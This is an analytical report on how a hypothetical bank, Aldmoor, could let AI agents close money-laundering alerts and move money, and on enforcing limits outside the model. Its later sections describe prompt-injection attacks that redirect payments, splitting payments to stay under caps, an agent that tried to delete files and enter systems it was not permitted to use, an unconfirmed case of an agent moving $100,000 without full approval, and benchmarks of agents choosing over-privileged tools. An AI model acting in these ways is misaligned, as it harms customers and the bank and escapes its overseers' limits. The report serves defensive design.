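Aldmoor could let the agent close one type of alert and send everything else to analysts. Suppose 2,000 alerts a month concern unusually large salary payments from employers that have paid the same customer for at least a year. At 20 minutes each, analysts spend 667 hours a month reviewing them. If only two of the 2,000 are suspicious, the agent would miss at most two a month, even if it closed all of them.

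That limit depends on knowing how many alerts are suspicious. If investigators re-examined 300 of these alerts and found none suspicious, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, or 20 alerts a month. They would need to examine about 3,000 and find none suspicious to be similarly confident that the rate was below 0.1%. A bank can gather that evidence over several months while people still make the decisions.

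Software should determine which alerts the agent may close, using facts such as the payment type and the length of the relationship. If the agent decides, text in a payment reference might mislead it into treating a suspicious transfer as a salary. Aldmoor should also exclude sanctions alerts, alerts about customers it has reported before and alerts where the agent couldn't view a relevant account. Launderers may still learn to use the permitted type of payment, for instance by setting up a company that pays false salaries, so the bank has to keep checking those payments.

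A general "low-risk" category is much less safe. The groups that Bank of America ignored also had low scores, partly because the system gave some high-risk factors only one point. Before an agent closes everything below a set score, investigators should examine alerts just below it, where a badly chosen threshold is easiest to detect.

### Delayed closure and automatic reopening

With delayed closure, the agent marks an alert for closure, but the alert stays open for a set period, such as 14 days. If Aldmoor's agent marked 8,560 alerts a month for closure, about 4,000 would be waiting at any time. If staff discovered a fault in the agent, they could cancel those closures together. The delay also gives reviewers time to examine a sample. If the US reporting period began with the agent's finding, at least 16 days of it would remain after the delay.

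A delay helps only if someone uses it to look for errors. Serious alerts still need a quick investigation, because the customer can keep moving money in the meantime.

Automatic reopening uses information that arrives after an alert is closed. Suppose Aldmoor reports the landscaping company and its investigator records the two-month-old foreign company as suspicious. Software could then search for closed alerts about other customers with links to the foreign company. It would find the bakery only if it also searched the owner's personal account, because the bakery made no payments abroad. The search should therefore include accounts directly linked to each customer, even if the agent that closed the alert had no access to them.

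A new alert about the same customer should also reopen the old one. Otherwise the agent might judge five small warnings separately and close each one, although together they would justify a report. A person should handle the reopened alert, since the same agent may well repeat its first decision.

A bank can't correct a wrongly closed case by reopening it if no new information arrives. Police requests are a useful prompt to reopen cases, but a bank shouldn't rely on them. For several years, outside events such as police inquiries and subpoenas prompted more than a third of Bank of America's investigations. The Legal 500 advises banks to treat a high share of such cases as a warning about their own monitoring.

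### Sampling closed cases

Aldmoor could let the agent close alerts and have its analysts check a sample thoroughly. Confirming all 8,560 proposed closures, as in the earlier example, would take four analysts about 685 hours a month. If they caught half of the errors, they would find five of the ten. In the same time, they could instead re-examine about 2,050 closures from the original records, at 20 minutes each.

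Suppose they start with the 500 closures in which the agent left an important account unopened, which contain five of the errors, and choose the rest at random. If they miss 5% of the suspicious alerts they examine, they will find between five and six errors on average, slightly more than by confirming everything. But if the errors are spread evenly across all the closures, they will find only about two. Sampling can therefore match confirmation, but only if the bank knows roughly where the agent goes wrong.

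The bank should decide in advance how many errors it will accept and what happens if it finds more. For example, Aldmoor could suspend the agent's authority to close cases if a random sample of 400 closures contains more than two errors. If the agent makes ten errors a month, chance would lead to a suspension in only about 1% of months. If an update caused one closure in ten to be wrong, the sample would contain about 40 errors and Aldmoor would see the problem at once. But if errors rose from 10 to 30 a month, Aldmoor would suspend the authority in only about one month in six, so it should also add up results over several months.

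Someone also has to act on the test results. Bank of America's tests repeatedly found problems below its threshold. According to The Legal 500, the bank's head of financial crimes had a manager repeat an unfavourable test in 2023, and the new test showed that the system was "working as intended". At Aldmoor, the person who can suspend the agent shouldn't be the manager whose budget depends on the staff savings.

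Undoing wrong closures can take a lot of work. NDTV Profit's *Bank of America Hit With $1.2 Billion Penalty* reports that the bank must now work with a third party to review past transactions for suspicious activity it may have missed. If Aldmoor discovered a fault after six months, re-examining all of its roughly 51,000 closures from that period would take some 17,000 hours. If Aldmoor could tell from its logs that the fault affected only the 500 closures a month with an unopened account, it could re-examine those 3,000 in 1,000 hours.

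## Authority to move or hold money

Aldmoor can reopen a wrongly closed alert six months later, even if the work is expensive, but it may be unable to recover a payment that its agent sent to the wrong account, even within minutes. The bank therefore has to know exactly what each of its payment tools controls.

### Eight powers over money

"The agent can make payments" sounds like one permission, but at Aldmoor it could mean any of eight.

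| Power | What it controls | What a misled agent could do with it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare a payment | The proposed payee, amount and date | Fill the queue with false payments that a checker might approve |
| Change payee details | The account that later payments go to | Redirect payments that other people prepare and approve |
| Approve | Whether a prepared payment may go out | Approve a fraud that someone else prepared |
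| Release | Whether and when an approved payment leaves | Send a payment twice, or after someone has cancelled it |
| Refund | Money returned to someone who paid | Pay out money that the bank doesn't owe |
| Raise a limit | How much can leave without further checks | Let someone else's larger payment through |
| Place a hold | A customer's access to their money | Cut off an innocent customer |
| Lift a hold | Whether a stopped payment or account starts again | Let a thief finish a transfer that the bank had stopped |

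Separating the approval of a payment from its release can stop a fraudulent payment even after staff have approved it. Jones Walker describes a US indictment of a group that allegedly used AI to imitate executives on calls. In October 2024 the group allegedly tricked employees of a New York investment bank into authorising a wire of about $2.85 million, but the back office stopped it. A month later, impostors allegedly took about $2.68 million from a Rhode Island bank. These cases involved deceived employees, but a separate release step would protect a bank in the same way if its AI agent were deceived.

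A refund can lose money even though it goes to someone who has already paid. Suppose a customer pays Aldmoor a $900 fee by card, asks the agent to refund it to a bank account by instant payment, and then successfully disputes the card payment. Aldmoor has received $900 and paid out $1,800. A refund tool should therefore return money only to the original account, by the original payment method, and never more than the original amount.

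An agent that can raise the limit on its own payments is not constrained by that limit. A bank might still class raising a limit as an administrative task, because it moves no money.

### How a payee edit and a routine payment combine

Suppose Aldmoor lets one agent update supplier records and prepare routine payments. Neither power seems dangerous, because editing a record doesn't send any money and every payment still needs a checker.

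1. An email that appears to come from the supplier says it has changed banks. The agent updates the account number.
2. Two weeks later, the agent prepares the $48,000 payment from a genuine invoice.
3. The checker compares the supplier's name, the amount and the invoice number. They all match, so the checker approves.
4. The payments team releases the money to the thief's account.

If a checker approves only the amount of a payment, the agent still chooses where the money goes. The receiving bank may not notice that the account number belongs to someone other than the named recipient. Under US wire-transfer law, it can generally rely on the number if it doesn't know that the name and number refer to different people. Banks in the UK and the euro area now compare the two before many payments, which helps unless the thief's account is in a similar name or the payer ignores the warning.

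The agent can also change the account number after the checker has approved the payment, if the payment system looks up the number at release. Aldmoor should store the account number inside the approved payment and cancel the approval if anyone edits the number. To confirm a change of account number, an employee should phone the supplier on a number already in the bank's files, not the one in the email.

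An agent that can both make purchases and transfer money between accounts can cause harm even without an attacker. Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* describes a hypothetical customer who asks an agent to buy something with a card that has no credit left. The agent finds money in another account and transfers it to complete the purchase, although the customer never offered that money.

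A bank can find these combinations by listing, for each type of payment, who can set the destination account, who can set the amount and who can release the money. If the agent sets the destination and nobody else checks it, the agent controls where the money goes, even if a person clicks "approve".

### Which payments a bank can get back

The harm from a wrong payment depends heavily on how the money is sent. The details vary by country and network, but the broad differences are stable.

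| Payment type | Can the payer get the money back? | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Card payment | Often. The cardholder disputes it, and the card network's rules can make the merchant's side repay (a chargeback) | Commonly around four months |
| Bank debit, in which the payee pulls money from the payer's account | Often, if the payer is a consumer. The payer's bank can return it | About 60 days for unauthorised debits in the US, eight weeks or more in the euro area |
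| Wire | Rarely. The sending bank can only ask for the money back | No general right once the receiving bank has accepted the payment |
| Instant payment | Rarely, for the same reason | Final within seconds, at any hour |
| Stablecoin, a digital token designed to hold a fixed value such as one dollar | Almost never, unless the recipient agrees | Final once the token's network confirms the transfer |

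In The Daily Upside's *Why Some Banks Are Blocking AI Access*, Danny Lohrfink of the financial planning company Wealth.com says there is "no undo button on a wire transfer". A bank may still recover a wire if it asks for the money back within minutes and the recipient hasn't moved it. Instant payments leave less time for this and also run at night, when fewer staff are watching. Some stablecoin issuers can freeze stolen tokens, but this doesn't return them to the owner.

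A single dollar threshold for every type of payment therefore makes little sense. Aldmoor might let its agent refund $1,000 to a card without approval but require a person to approve an instant payment of $200.

A chargeback only moves the loss to the merchant, who may have already shipped the goods. An agent that makes many reversible mistakes therefore still costs someone money.

### Caps, approved payees and splitting

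Suppose Aldmoor's refund agent may send up to $1,000 per payment without approval, and an attacker wants $48,000. The agent can send 49 payments of $990. At one payment a second, that takes less than a minute, and each payment is under the cap.

KPMG's *Your money, their agent* lists among its warning signs many small transfers just under the thresholds, sequenced to avoid limits on speed and amount across different payment systems. A human thief could do the same, but would have to enter each payment by hand.

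Cumulative limits work better because they count the total. The table assumes one payment a second and enough money in the account.

| Limits in force | Most the agent can send in an hour | Most it can send in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 per payment | $3.6 million | No fixed limit |
| Also $5,000 per calendar day | $10,000, by paying just before and just after midnight | About $150,000 |
| Also $5,000 in any 24 hours | $5,000 | About $150,000 |
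| Also $20,000 in any 30 days | $5,000 | $20,000 |

If Aldmoor's genuine refunds come to about $12,000 a month, the last limit leaves room for a busy month. When the agent reaches it, the software can let the agent keep preparing refunds for staff to release, so the bank doesn't have to stop paying them. The Financial Stability Board's June consultation paper described a similar arrangement, where a system moves in stages from autonomous to human operation instead of shutting down completely.

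A cumulative limit is easy to defeat if it doesn't count every payment. Ten copies of the refund agent with a $5,000 daily limit each can send $50,000 a day, so the limit has to cover all the copies together. It also has to add up cards, wires and instant payments. The software must reserve each amount against the limit before it sends the money. Otherwise, when $4,600 has already gone out, it can approve two $400 refunds that arrive together and exceed the $5,000 limit, because neither refund is in the total yet.

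An approved-payee list limits even a hijacked agent to paying suppliers that the bank knows. A bank is much more likely to recover a duplicate payment from a real supplier than a payment to a thief. The list fails if the agent can edit it, as in the $48,000 example. It also fails if it includes a payment processor or a cryptocurrency exchange, because the approved name doesn't identify who finally receives the money. A dishonest supplier on the list can still send an inflated invoice.

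Limits work best together. KPMG advises firms to limit what an agent can do, with whom, how fast and for how much, and to require human approval for high-risk actions. If Aldmoor could choose only two limits, a payee list that the agent can't edit and a cap on total payments over 30 days would prevent more harm than a low cap on each payment.

### The Financial Stability Board's guidance

The Board's June consultation paper suggested audit trails of agents' transactions, in addition to the approval threshold and restricted access to payment systems described earlier. It also singled out customers' money as needing special care.

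The risk-based triggers in the FSB's final guidance could protect a bank better than a value threshold, which an agent can get around by splitting payments. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), a Greek report on the guidance, says the intensity of human oversight should depend on how important and risky the use is, and on how autonomous, complex and explainable the AI is.

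It is unclear which of the June payment controls the Board kept. CNA, InfoCom, PYMNTS and DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) all describe the final guidance without mentioning the value threshold or the restriction on access to payment systems. A bank should check the final text before citing either control as the Board's current position.

The guidance isn't binding. DIGIT reports that the Board presents its twelve practices as a flexible framework that firms can adapt to their size and risks. GFMA (2026), a trade association for large financial firms, asked the Board to keep its approach principles-based and not to turn its practices and case studies into prescriptive rules. This flexibility lets a bank choose better triggers than a fixed amount, but also ones that almost never apply.

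Dropping the comparison with "synthetic employees" makes sense especially for payments. An employee who may pay up to $1,000 usually understands that the bank also doesn't want them to make 49 payments of $990. The Board now warns that agents "may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways". For example, an agent told to pay every invoice by Friday might split one into smaller payments to avoid waiting for approval. DIGIT also describes one of the Board's case studies, in which a large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter systems the agents had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files.

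Aldmoor could require approval whenever any of these conditions applies:

- The payee is new, or its details changed in the last 30 days.
- Payments to the payee over seven days would exceed $1,000 in total.
- The bank can't easily reverse the payment, and the amount exceeds $200.
- The payment settles part of an invoice, and the whole invoice exceeds $1,000.

### Holds and the people they affect

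A hold can be worse for the customer than a wrong payment, even though leaving money where it is seems cautious. Suppose a customer receives $2,600 in wages on Friday and owes $1,400 in rent on Saturday. On Friday night Aldmoor's agent mistakes a purchase for theft and freezes the account, and nobody reviews the freeze until Monday. The rent payment fails, and the customer has no money for food over the weekend.

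An agent's holds can easily affect more innocent customers than thieves. If the agent flags 100 payments a month as likely theft and 20 of them are, at an average of $3,000 each, the holds could save up to $60,000. But the other 80 payments belong to customers who have done nothing wrong. The bank's fraud figures would include the $60,000 saved but not these customers' late fees and missed meals, because those fall on the customers.

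Customers who use their own agents may face more holds. Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026) explains that many fraud systems treat a rapid series of payment requests as a sign that someone has broken into the account, but an agent can legitimately make such a series in seconds. TechRadar's *Bank of America tells customers to stop sharing banking passwords* reports that some customers have lost access to their accounts after banks flagged purchases by AI agents, though it gives no numbers.

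An automatic hold is justified when money is about to leave by a method the bank can't reverse and no one can review the payment in time. An instant payment to a new payee at 2 a.m. meets that test. The landscaping company's three-week pattern of cash deposits usually doesn't, since an investigator can decide in the morning whether to stop the next wire. A sudden hold could also reveal to the owner that the bank has filed a suspicious activity report.

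The hold should be as narrow as possible. A thief who gets into a customer's account will usually try to pay a new payee, so Aldmoor's agent can block most of the theft by stopping only payments to new or recently changed payees. Recently changed payees are included because the thief might replace the landlord's account number with their own. The customer can still pay rent and bills and make ordinary card purchases.

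A person should then confirm or lift the hold within a fixed time, such as two hours. Aldmoor also has to decide whether the hold continues or lapses if nobody reviews it in time. Continuing it would make an innocent customer wait because the bank is short of staff, while letting it lapse may mean a thief only has to wait. Letting it lapse seems fairer in most cases, because the bank then bears the consequences of its own missed review and has a reason to employ enough reviewers. At 15 minutes each, 100 reviews a month would take only 25 hours, although someone has to be available at night.

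Under UK rules in force since October 2024, a bank can delay a payment for up to four business days if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. A high fraud score that nobody can explain may not count as reasonable grounds. If a person confirms that the customer is on a sanctions list, however, the hold can't expire, because the law requires the bank to keep the money frozen.

A person should have to approve lifting a hold, even where the agent can place one alone. Otherwise, an attacker who controls the agent could release a stopped payment. Attackers could also abuse the power to place holds, for example by planting text in a payment reference to make a competitor look like a thief. Limiting how many holds the agent can place in an hour would contain the damage from that attack, or from a faulty update that would otherwise freeze thousands of accounts.

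### Who bears the loss

If Aldmoor's own agent takes money from a US, UK or EU customer who never asked for the payment, Aldmoor generally has to refund it. If the agent sends Aldmoor's own $48,000 to a thief, Aldmoor still owes the supplier and has to try to recover the money from the thief. The bank may have a claim against the agent's vendor, depending on their contract. The difficult cases involve agents that customers choose themselves.

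In the US, Regulation E covers most electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, though generally not wires. It limits a consumer's loss from an unauthorised transfer, usually to $50 if they report a stolen card or login within two business days. But a transfer doesn't count as unauthorised if the customer gave the login to the person who made it and hadn't told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. Under the official commentary, the customer is liable even if that person went beyond what the customer allowed, for example if a relative borrowed a bank card and withdrew more than agreed.

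Jones Walker points out that the people who wrote these rules had only a "person" in mind. Lawyers could fit an AI agent into them in several ways:

- The agent is like the relative with the card, so the customer bears the loss.
- The agent is only software, so the transfer is the customer's own and the customer bears the loss.
- The customer agreed to one task, and nobody with authority made the extra transfer, so the bank bears the loss.

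Prompt injection makes it harder to decide whether a transfer was authorised. Regulation E treats a transfer as unauthorised if a thief made it with a login obtained by fraud. If a thief hijacks the agent with text on a web page, the customer can argue that the thief made the transfer. The bank can answer that the thief never had the login and that the customer chose to give the login to an agent that strangers could control.

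Wires fall mostly under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that US states have adopted. If a business customer's agent sends a wire that the business didn't want, the business usually bears the loss as long as the bank followed an agreed security procedure in good faith and the procedure was commercially reasonable. The business can recover if it proves that the order came neither from anyone it had entrusted with payments nor from someone who got in through its systems. A company that gave its agent the payment login would struggle to prove that. Courts may still have to decide whether a procedure is commercially reasonable if it can't distinguish an agent from an employee. KPMG expects disputes over agents under both Regulation E and Article 4A.

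In the UK and the EU, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it. The bank must quickly refund an unauthorised payment, and the customer normally bears at most £35 (UK) or €50 (EU) of the loss unless they acted fraudulently or were grossly negligent. These rules seem to protect the customer better than Regulation E does. However, a bank could argue that giving a password to an agent was grossly negligent, or that consent to the agent's task included the payment.

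UK and EU banks must also apply strong customer authentication to most electronic payments, which means checking two independent things, such as a PIN and a fingerprint. As Freshfields explains, an agent can't provide a fingerprint, so firms are considering temporary tokens that show the customer has already passed the check. No current rule explicitly covers authentication that a non-human starts. This could affect who bears a loss, because a bank that didn't apply the required checks generally can't pass any of it on to an honest customer.

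Freshfields suggests that UK regulators might borrow from the rules on authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending money. The sending bank must reimburse most victims, up to £85,000, and splits the cost equally with the receiving bank. The comparison works best for a hijacked agent, because nobody has committed fraud when an agent books the wrong holiday by mistake.

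The Financial Stability Board's draft did little to settle these questions. In its response to the consultation, Foveal Risk Advisory objected that the draft treated human oversight as an internal control and didn't address what happens to customers' payment rights. It asked the Board to list liability for unauthorised agent actions as a separate risk.

### Banks that block customers' agents

Large US banks have responded mainly by keeping customers' agents out. On 22 October 2026 Axios reported that banks had found agents operating inside customers' accounts, often with a login that the customer had supplied. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* describes the restrictions:

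- Citigroup doesn't let outside agents log in to customer accounts or make transactions through its digital platforms. It allows limited read-only access through approved open-banking providers, which connect to accounts with the customer's permission.
- Bank of America is restricting agents' access, as the Financial Times first reported. Its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, wants a human involved when money leaves an account.
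- JPMorgan Chase and Morgan Stanley are blocking outside agents.
- Charles Schwab, a brokerage, blocks major agents between ten and thirty times a week or so, by its chief executive's account. It is building a connection that will let agents read balances and do research but not move money.

There is little evidence that agents have misdirected customers' money. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* reports that the activity Axios and Reuters described had led to no confirmed customer losses. Morgan Stanley said it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms. An industry source told Reuters that an agent's activity isn't automatically unauthorised if the customer shared the login voluntarily.

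The law firm Jones Walker repeats an example in which an agent reset a customer's password, changed which accounts could approve transfers, and moved $100,000 out without the customer's full approval. The firm doesn't name the customer, the bank, the agent or the date. It appears to have taken the story from American Banker, but it doesn't identify the article. Until someone traces the original report, the story is an unconfirmed anecdote. The combination of powers is plausible, though, since resetting a password and changing an approver would each look like routine account maintenance.

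The case against letting agents move money is therefore based more on possible losses than on known ones. The simulated attacks described earlier show that attackers can sometimes hijack an agent's payments, and a wire or an instant payment may be impossible to recover. It is also legally unclear who would cover the loss. These are good reasons for a bank to start with read-only access.

Banks also have a commercial reason to stop agents from moving money. Lohrfink told The Daily Upside that banks profit when customers leave cash in accounts that pay little interest, and an agent could keep moving that cash to whichever bank paid most. The safety concerns may still be valid, but either motive could lead a bank to refuse transfers by agents, so a refusal isn't by itself evidence of how dangerous the transfers are.

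Blocks on agents may also be hard to enforce. According to Jones Walker, agents often run in browsers that carry no identifying information, and some imitate human typing and clicking. Banks will find it easier to block agents that identify themselves than those that pretend to be the customer. Demand for agents is also growing. Meta's Muse agent reached 2.5 million US downloads between 8 and 19 September. If banks offer no approved way to pay through an agent, some customers will give an agent their password, which would let it empty the account.

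### Payment mandates

Several companies are building an alternative in which the customer gives the agent a narrow permission to pay. Visa and Mastercard announced schemes of this kind in 2025. According to Freshfields, the card networks generally replace the card details with a single-purpose token, on which the customer can set spending and usage limits. Another model is a wallet that the customer fills in advance, so an agent with a $200 wallet can lose at most $200. Some platforms admit only registered agents, and payment firms can also compare each payment with the customer's original instruction.

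Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), published in September 2025, uses digitally signed statements called mandates. If the customer is present, they sign the exact basket and price. If the agent will buy something later, the customer signs conditions for the purchase, such as a maximum price and an expiry date. The merchant and the payment firms can check the signature, and it later serves as evidence of what the customer agreed to.

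A mandate is much safer than a shared password. Suppose a customer with $20,000 in the bank wants a flight to Lisbon for under $300. A hijacked agent with the password could try to take all $20,000, while one with a single-use mandate could waste at most $300. But a purchase can meet the mandate's conditions and still be a bad choice. If the customer forgot to specify the date, the agent could buy a $290 flight on the wrong day. The limit must apply to total spending, because an agent with a mandate for "$300 per purchase" can keep buying.

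Bank of America seems open to something like this. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* reports that the bank is developing liability rules for payments that an AI authorises, and is working with AI companies to make sure that a human authorises money leaving an account. A signed basket would meet that requirement, but it is less clear whether conditions signed a week earlier would, because nobody approves the actual purchase.

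UK law also gives banks reasons both to let agents make payments and to restrict them. The FCA's Consumer Duty requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Freshfields asks whether this could oblige a bank to support customers who want agents to pay for them, but says that avoiding disproportionate risk could mean restricting agents' access altogether. Small card purchases are the best place to start, since a chargeback may correct a mistake. Open banking also lets agents start payments directly between bank accounts, which can be much harder to reverse.

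Aldmoor could use the same idea for its agent. When a checker approves the supplier's invoice, software could create a permission for one payment of $48,000 to one account number, valid for five days. The agent could choose when to pay within those five days, but changing the supplier's record would no longer redirect the payment.

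## Enforcing the limits outside the model

Aldmoor's permission for one payment of $48,000 protects the money only if software checks each payment against it and blocks any that don't match. If the bank instead writes "pay only what a checker has approved" into the agent's instructions, the only safeguard is how the model interprets them.

### Why "do not send payments" is not a limit

Instructing an agent not to make payments only makes them less likely. If the agent's login can release payments, a prompt injection or a misreading can still produce the call, and the surrounding software will carry it out. Removing that permission from the login blocks the payment regardless of what the model has read.

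Instructions can also disappear during a long task. When the text grows too long, many agents replace the older part with a summary, which may omit an instruction. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, cite a test in which such summaries kept only 17% of users' constraints on average. They also cite a study of the rule files that developers write for agents, in which 84% to 96% of the security rules had no matching control in software. Aldmoor can run the same check by taking each "never" in an agent's instructions and looking for the control that would stop the action if the model ignored the instruction.

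### Choosing more power than the task needs

Agents can use more authority than a task needs even when no one is attacking them. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated tasks in areas such as business, databases and healthcare. Each task comes with three ordinary tools and three that carry more authority or skip a safeguard. Any of the six can complete the task. To change an employee's manager, for example, the agent can use the normal HR process or write directly to the employee database. The first call to each ordinary tool returns a temporary error. The benchmark counts a failure if the agent uses one of the more powerful tools before trying all three ordinary ones.

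Six of the eleven models failed in more than 30% of tasks. Failure rates ranged from 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.9% for the small model Qwen3-8B, with GPT-5.2 at 9.7%. Tool errors made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in only 5 tasks, but it turned to one in 13 tasks after one ordinary tool had failed and in 35 after two had failed. Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably help. One such method raised a small model's refusal rate from 22% to 86%, but the model's failure rate on ToolPrivBench also rose, from 50% to 61%.

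Bank systems time out regularly. If Aldmoor's case-note tool fails and the agent also has a tool that can edit the whole case file, it may use that tool to add its note.

*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) tested whether labelling tools by privilege makes agents less likely to choose more powerful tools than they need. The researchers added each tool's type of access (read, write or administer) and a privilege cost from 1 to 10 to its description, then ran all 544 tasks on eight models. They also tried instructing the models to use the least powerful tool and to retry before moving to a stronger one. The table shows how often five of the models used a powerful tool at any point in a task.

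| Model | No help | Labels | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 87% | 77% | 69% | 57% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 77% | 73% | 54% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 63% | 71% | 67% | 51% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16% | 10% | 5% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8% | 6% | 2% | 3% |

The labels look better on ToolPrivBench's own measure, which fell from 38% to 19% for Qwen3.5-397B, but much of that fall came from the agent using powerful tools later rather than avoiding them. In one task without labels, the agent tried one ordinary tool, got an error and switched to a powerful one. With labels, it tried all three ordinary tools once and then used the same powerful tool. With labels and the instruction, it retried the first ordinary tool, and the retry worked.

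Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a powerful tool, but without help it completed only 20% of the tasks. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. The benchmark counts those tasks as incomplete, but a bank would often prefer that the model stop and report the errors, at least for payments.

The exact failure rates depend on the set-up. Yang and colleagues measured 56% for Llama-3.1-8B, while Parkinson and colleagues measured 13% for the same model on the same tasks. The evidence that labels lower the rate is stronger, because adding an irrelevant detail in the same format, the tool's response time, didn't meaningfully lower any model's rate. Parkinson and colleagues conclude that labels complement enforcement but can't replace it. Labels take almost no effort to add, so Aldmoor should add them, but withholding the powerful tool from the agent is more reliable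 because a timeout then causes only a delay.

### One tool call, step by step

Suppose a checker has approved the $48,000 payment and Aldmoor's payment agent calls the release tool. The call passes through six steps, all in software outside the model.

1. Identity. The agent calls under its own name, not under a clerk's login or an account that several programs share. This stops other agents from using its permissions, and it lets staff switch off one agent without stopping the rest.
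2. Short-lived credential. The software around the agent obtains a key that works for ten minutes and only for the release tool. The model never sees the key, so it can't reveal it, and a thief who later finds the key in an old file can't use it.
3. Policy check. Software compares the tool and every argument with the agent's grant. This stops a misled agent from changing the account number or going over a limit.
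4. Approval. Software looks for the checker's approval in the bank's own records and holds the call if there is none. This stops a payment that nobody authorised, even if the agent writes that the checker has agreed.
5. Execution. Software sends exactly the fields that passed the check. If it let the agent fill in the form again, the payment that left the bank could differ from the one that passed.
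6. Log entry. Software records the call, the checks and the result where the agent can't alter them. The entry doesn't stop this payment, but it stops an error from staying hidden or impossible to explain.

If the policy service or the approval record is unavailable, the software should refuse the call. The payment system should also accept payments from the agent only through this route. An agent with a browser logged in to the payment system would bypass all six steps.

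The policy check can return more than a yes or no. Singapore's non-binding framework "Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime" (July 2026) has four outcomes: execute, execute and flag, hold for approval, and deny. At Aldmoor, a $40 refund to the original card could execute at once, and a customer's fourth refund in a month could execute with a flag. The first payment to a new supplier would wait for approval, and the software would deny a payment whose account number differs from the approved one. Flagging suits card refunds, but staff would see a flag on an instant payment too late to stop the payment, so Aldmoor should hold doubtful instant payments.

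### Permission for the arguments

Many agent systems check only which tools an agent may use. Shah and Kathrotia cite an audit of three frameworks for building agents. All three controlled which tools the agent could see, but none checked the values in each call by default.

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) shows why a list of permitted tools is too weak for payments. For example, a user asks an agent to pay $100 to BillPay, but an attacker's text tells the agent to pay Mallory instead. Both calls use the same tool and the same amount, so the list allows both, and so does a cap on the amount.

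ToolFence, the defence that Li and colleagues propose, ties the recipient and the amount to the authenticated request, which software has confirmed came from the user. Before the agent starts, a separate language model reads only that request and a trusted list of tools. It writes a permission for one call to the payment tool, with BillPay as the recipient and $100 as the amount. A monitor with no language model then compares each call with the permission. The payment to Mallory fails because the recipient doesn't match. The attacker's text can influence what the agent proposes, but it can't create a permission. If the user asks the agent to pay whoever a particular bill names, the permission specifies which file the recipient must come from.

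Li and colleagues compared ToolFence with eleven other defences. The table shows their results with the model Qwen3-max for ToolFence and CaMeL, an earlier design that tracks where each piece of data came from. AgentDojo is the simulated environment described earlier. AgentLAB tests longer attacks that spread their text over many records.

| Measure | No defence | ToolFence | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
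| Successful attacks, AgentDojo | 21.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary tasks completed, AgentDojo | 66.3% | 64.3% | 43.1% |
| Average time per task, 200 AgentDojo runs | 6.3 seconds | 10.3 seconds | 81.7 seconds |
| Successful attacks, AgentLAB | 76.3% | 29.4% | 35.2% |

Much of the protection comes from checking arguments. In a test on another model, Llama3.3-70B, removing only that check raised the share of successful attacks from 5.1% to 24.0%. But permissions that nobody can extend are too strict. With a reviewer, an isolated model that can approve a missing step, the agent completed 44% of tasks under attack. When Li and colleagues removed the reviewer, it completed 36%, less than the 40% it completed with no defence.

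The AgentLAB result is more worrying for a bank. In these attacks, each planted record looks like a normal part of the job, and the harmful step seems necessary by the time the agent reaches it. The tasks came from office work, but an agent investigating money laundering also reads many records that outsiders can influence.

Li and colleagues also measured how much a permission has to specify. They collected 285 unauthorised calls, partly from AgentDojo's banking tasks. A permission that named only the tool let through 89% of them. When the permission also specified the source of each value, the stage of the task and the number of uses, only five calls got through. The researchers had added some of the violations themselves, including repeated calls, so the figures show that each check works but don't measure how common each kind of attack is.

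All five remaining calls came from one task, in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's. ToolFence can't detect this, because the number did come from the user. It will also pass the payment if a forged email persuades an Aldmoor clerk to enter a thief's account number, so the phone call to the supplier is still necessary.

### Progent and risk-based tool exposure

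Progent also checks arguments, but it uses written rules. As Shah and Kathrotia describe it, a language model drafts rules about tools and their arguments, and ordinary software applies them to each call. One of Aldmoor's rules might allow the release tool to pay only accounts listed in the supplier file. The model can update the rules as the task develops, but any change that would allow more needs approval. Progent finds such changes with a solver, a program that tests logical statements.

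The bank's compliance staff can read such rules and test them before the agent runs, which is an advantage. But a language model writes the draft, and if the draft doesn't restrict the recipient, the software will apply that faulty rule every time. In *AutoDojo*, at most 11% of attacks succeeded against Progent. That result isn't comparable with ToolFence's 0%, which comes from fixed attacks on different models. Li and colleagues also left Progent out of their comparison, so it isn't clear which of the two systems is safer, or how they compare on cost and task completion.

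Risk-based tool exposure hides a dangerous tool until the agent needs it and has authority to use it, instead of waiting for the agent to make a bad call. In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Babu (2026) propose a version in which every tool has a risk level and each risky tool also has a condition that must be met before it appears. For example, the tool that transfers funds appears only after a trusted step has recorded that the payment is confirmed.

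Iyer and Babu ran 240 simulated attacks on each of seven models. They compared their method, risk-based exposure, with a filter that shows the tools needed for the next step but ignores risk. The attacker obtained a risky call in 25% of attempts with the filter and in none with risk-based exposure. Agents using risk-based exposure still completed every task that legitimately needed a risky tool. The method used about 17% more tokens (the units in which models process text) per task.

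These figures are less impressive than they look. They are identical for all seven models because the outcome hardly depends on the model, which can't call a tool that isn't on its list. The 25% is just the share of tasks in which the simpler filter showed the risky tool too early. Iyer and Babu also wrote the tasks, risk levels and conditions. When they gave risk too little weight in their simulation, the method failed half of the tasks that needed a risky tool.

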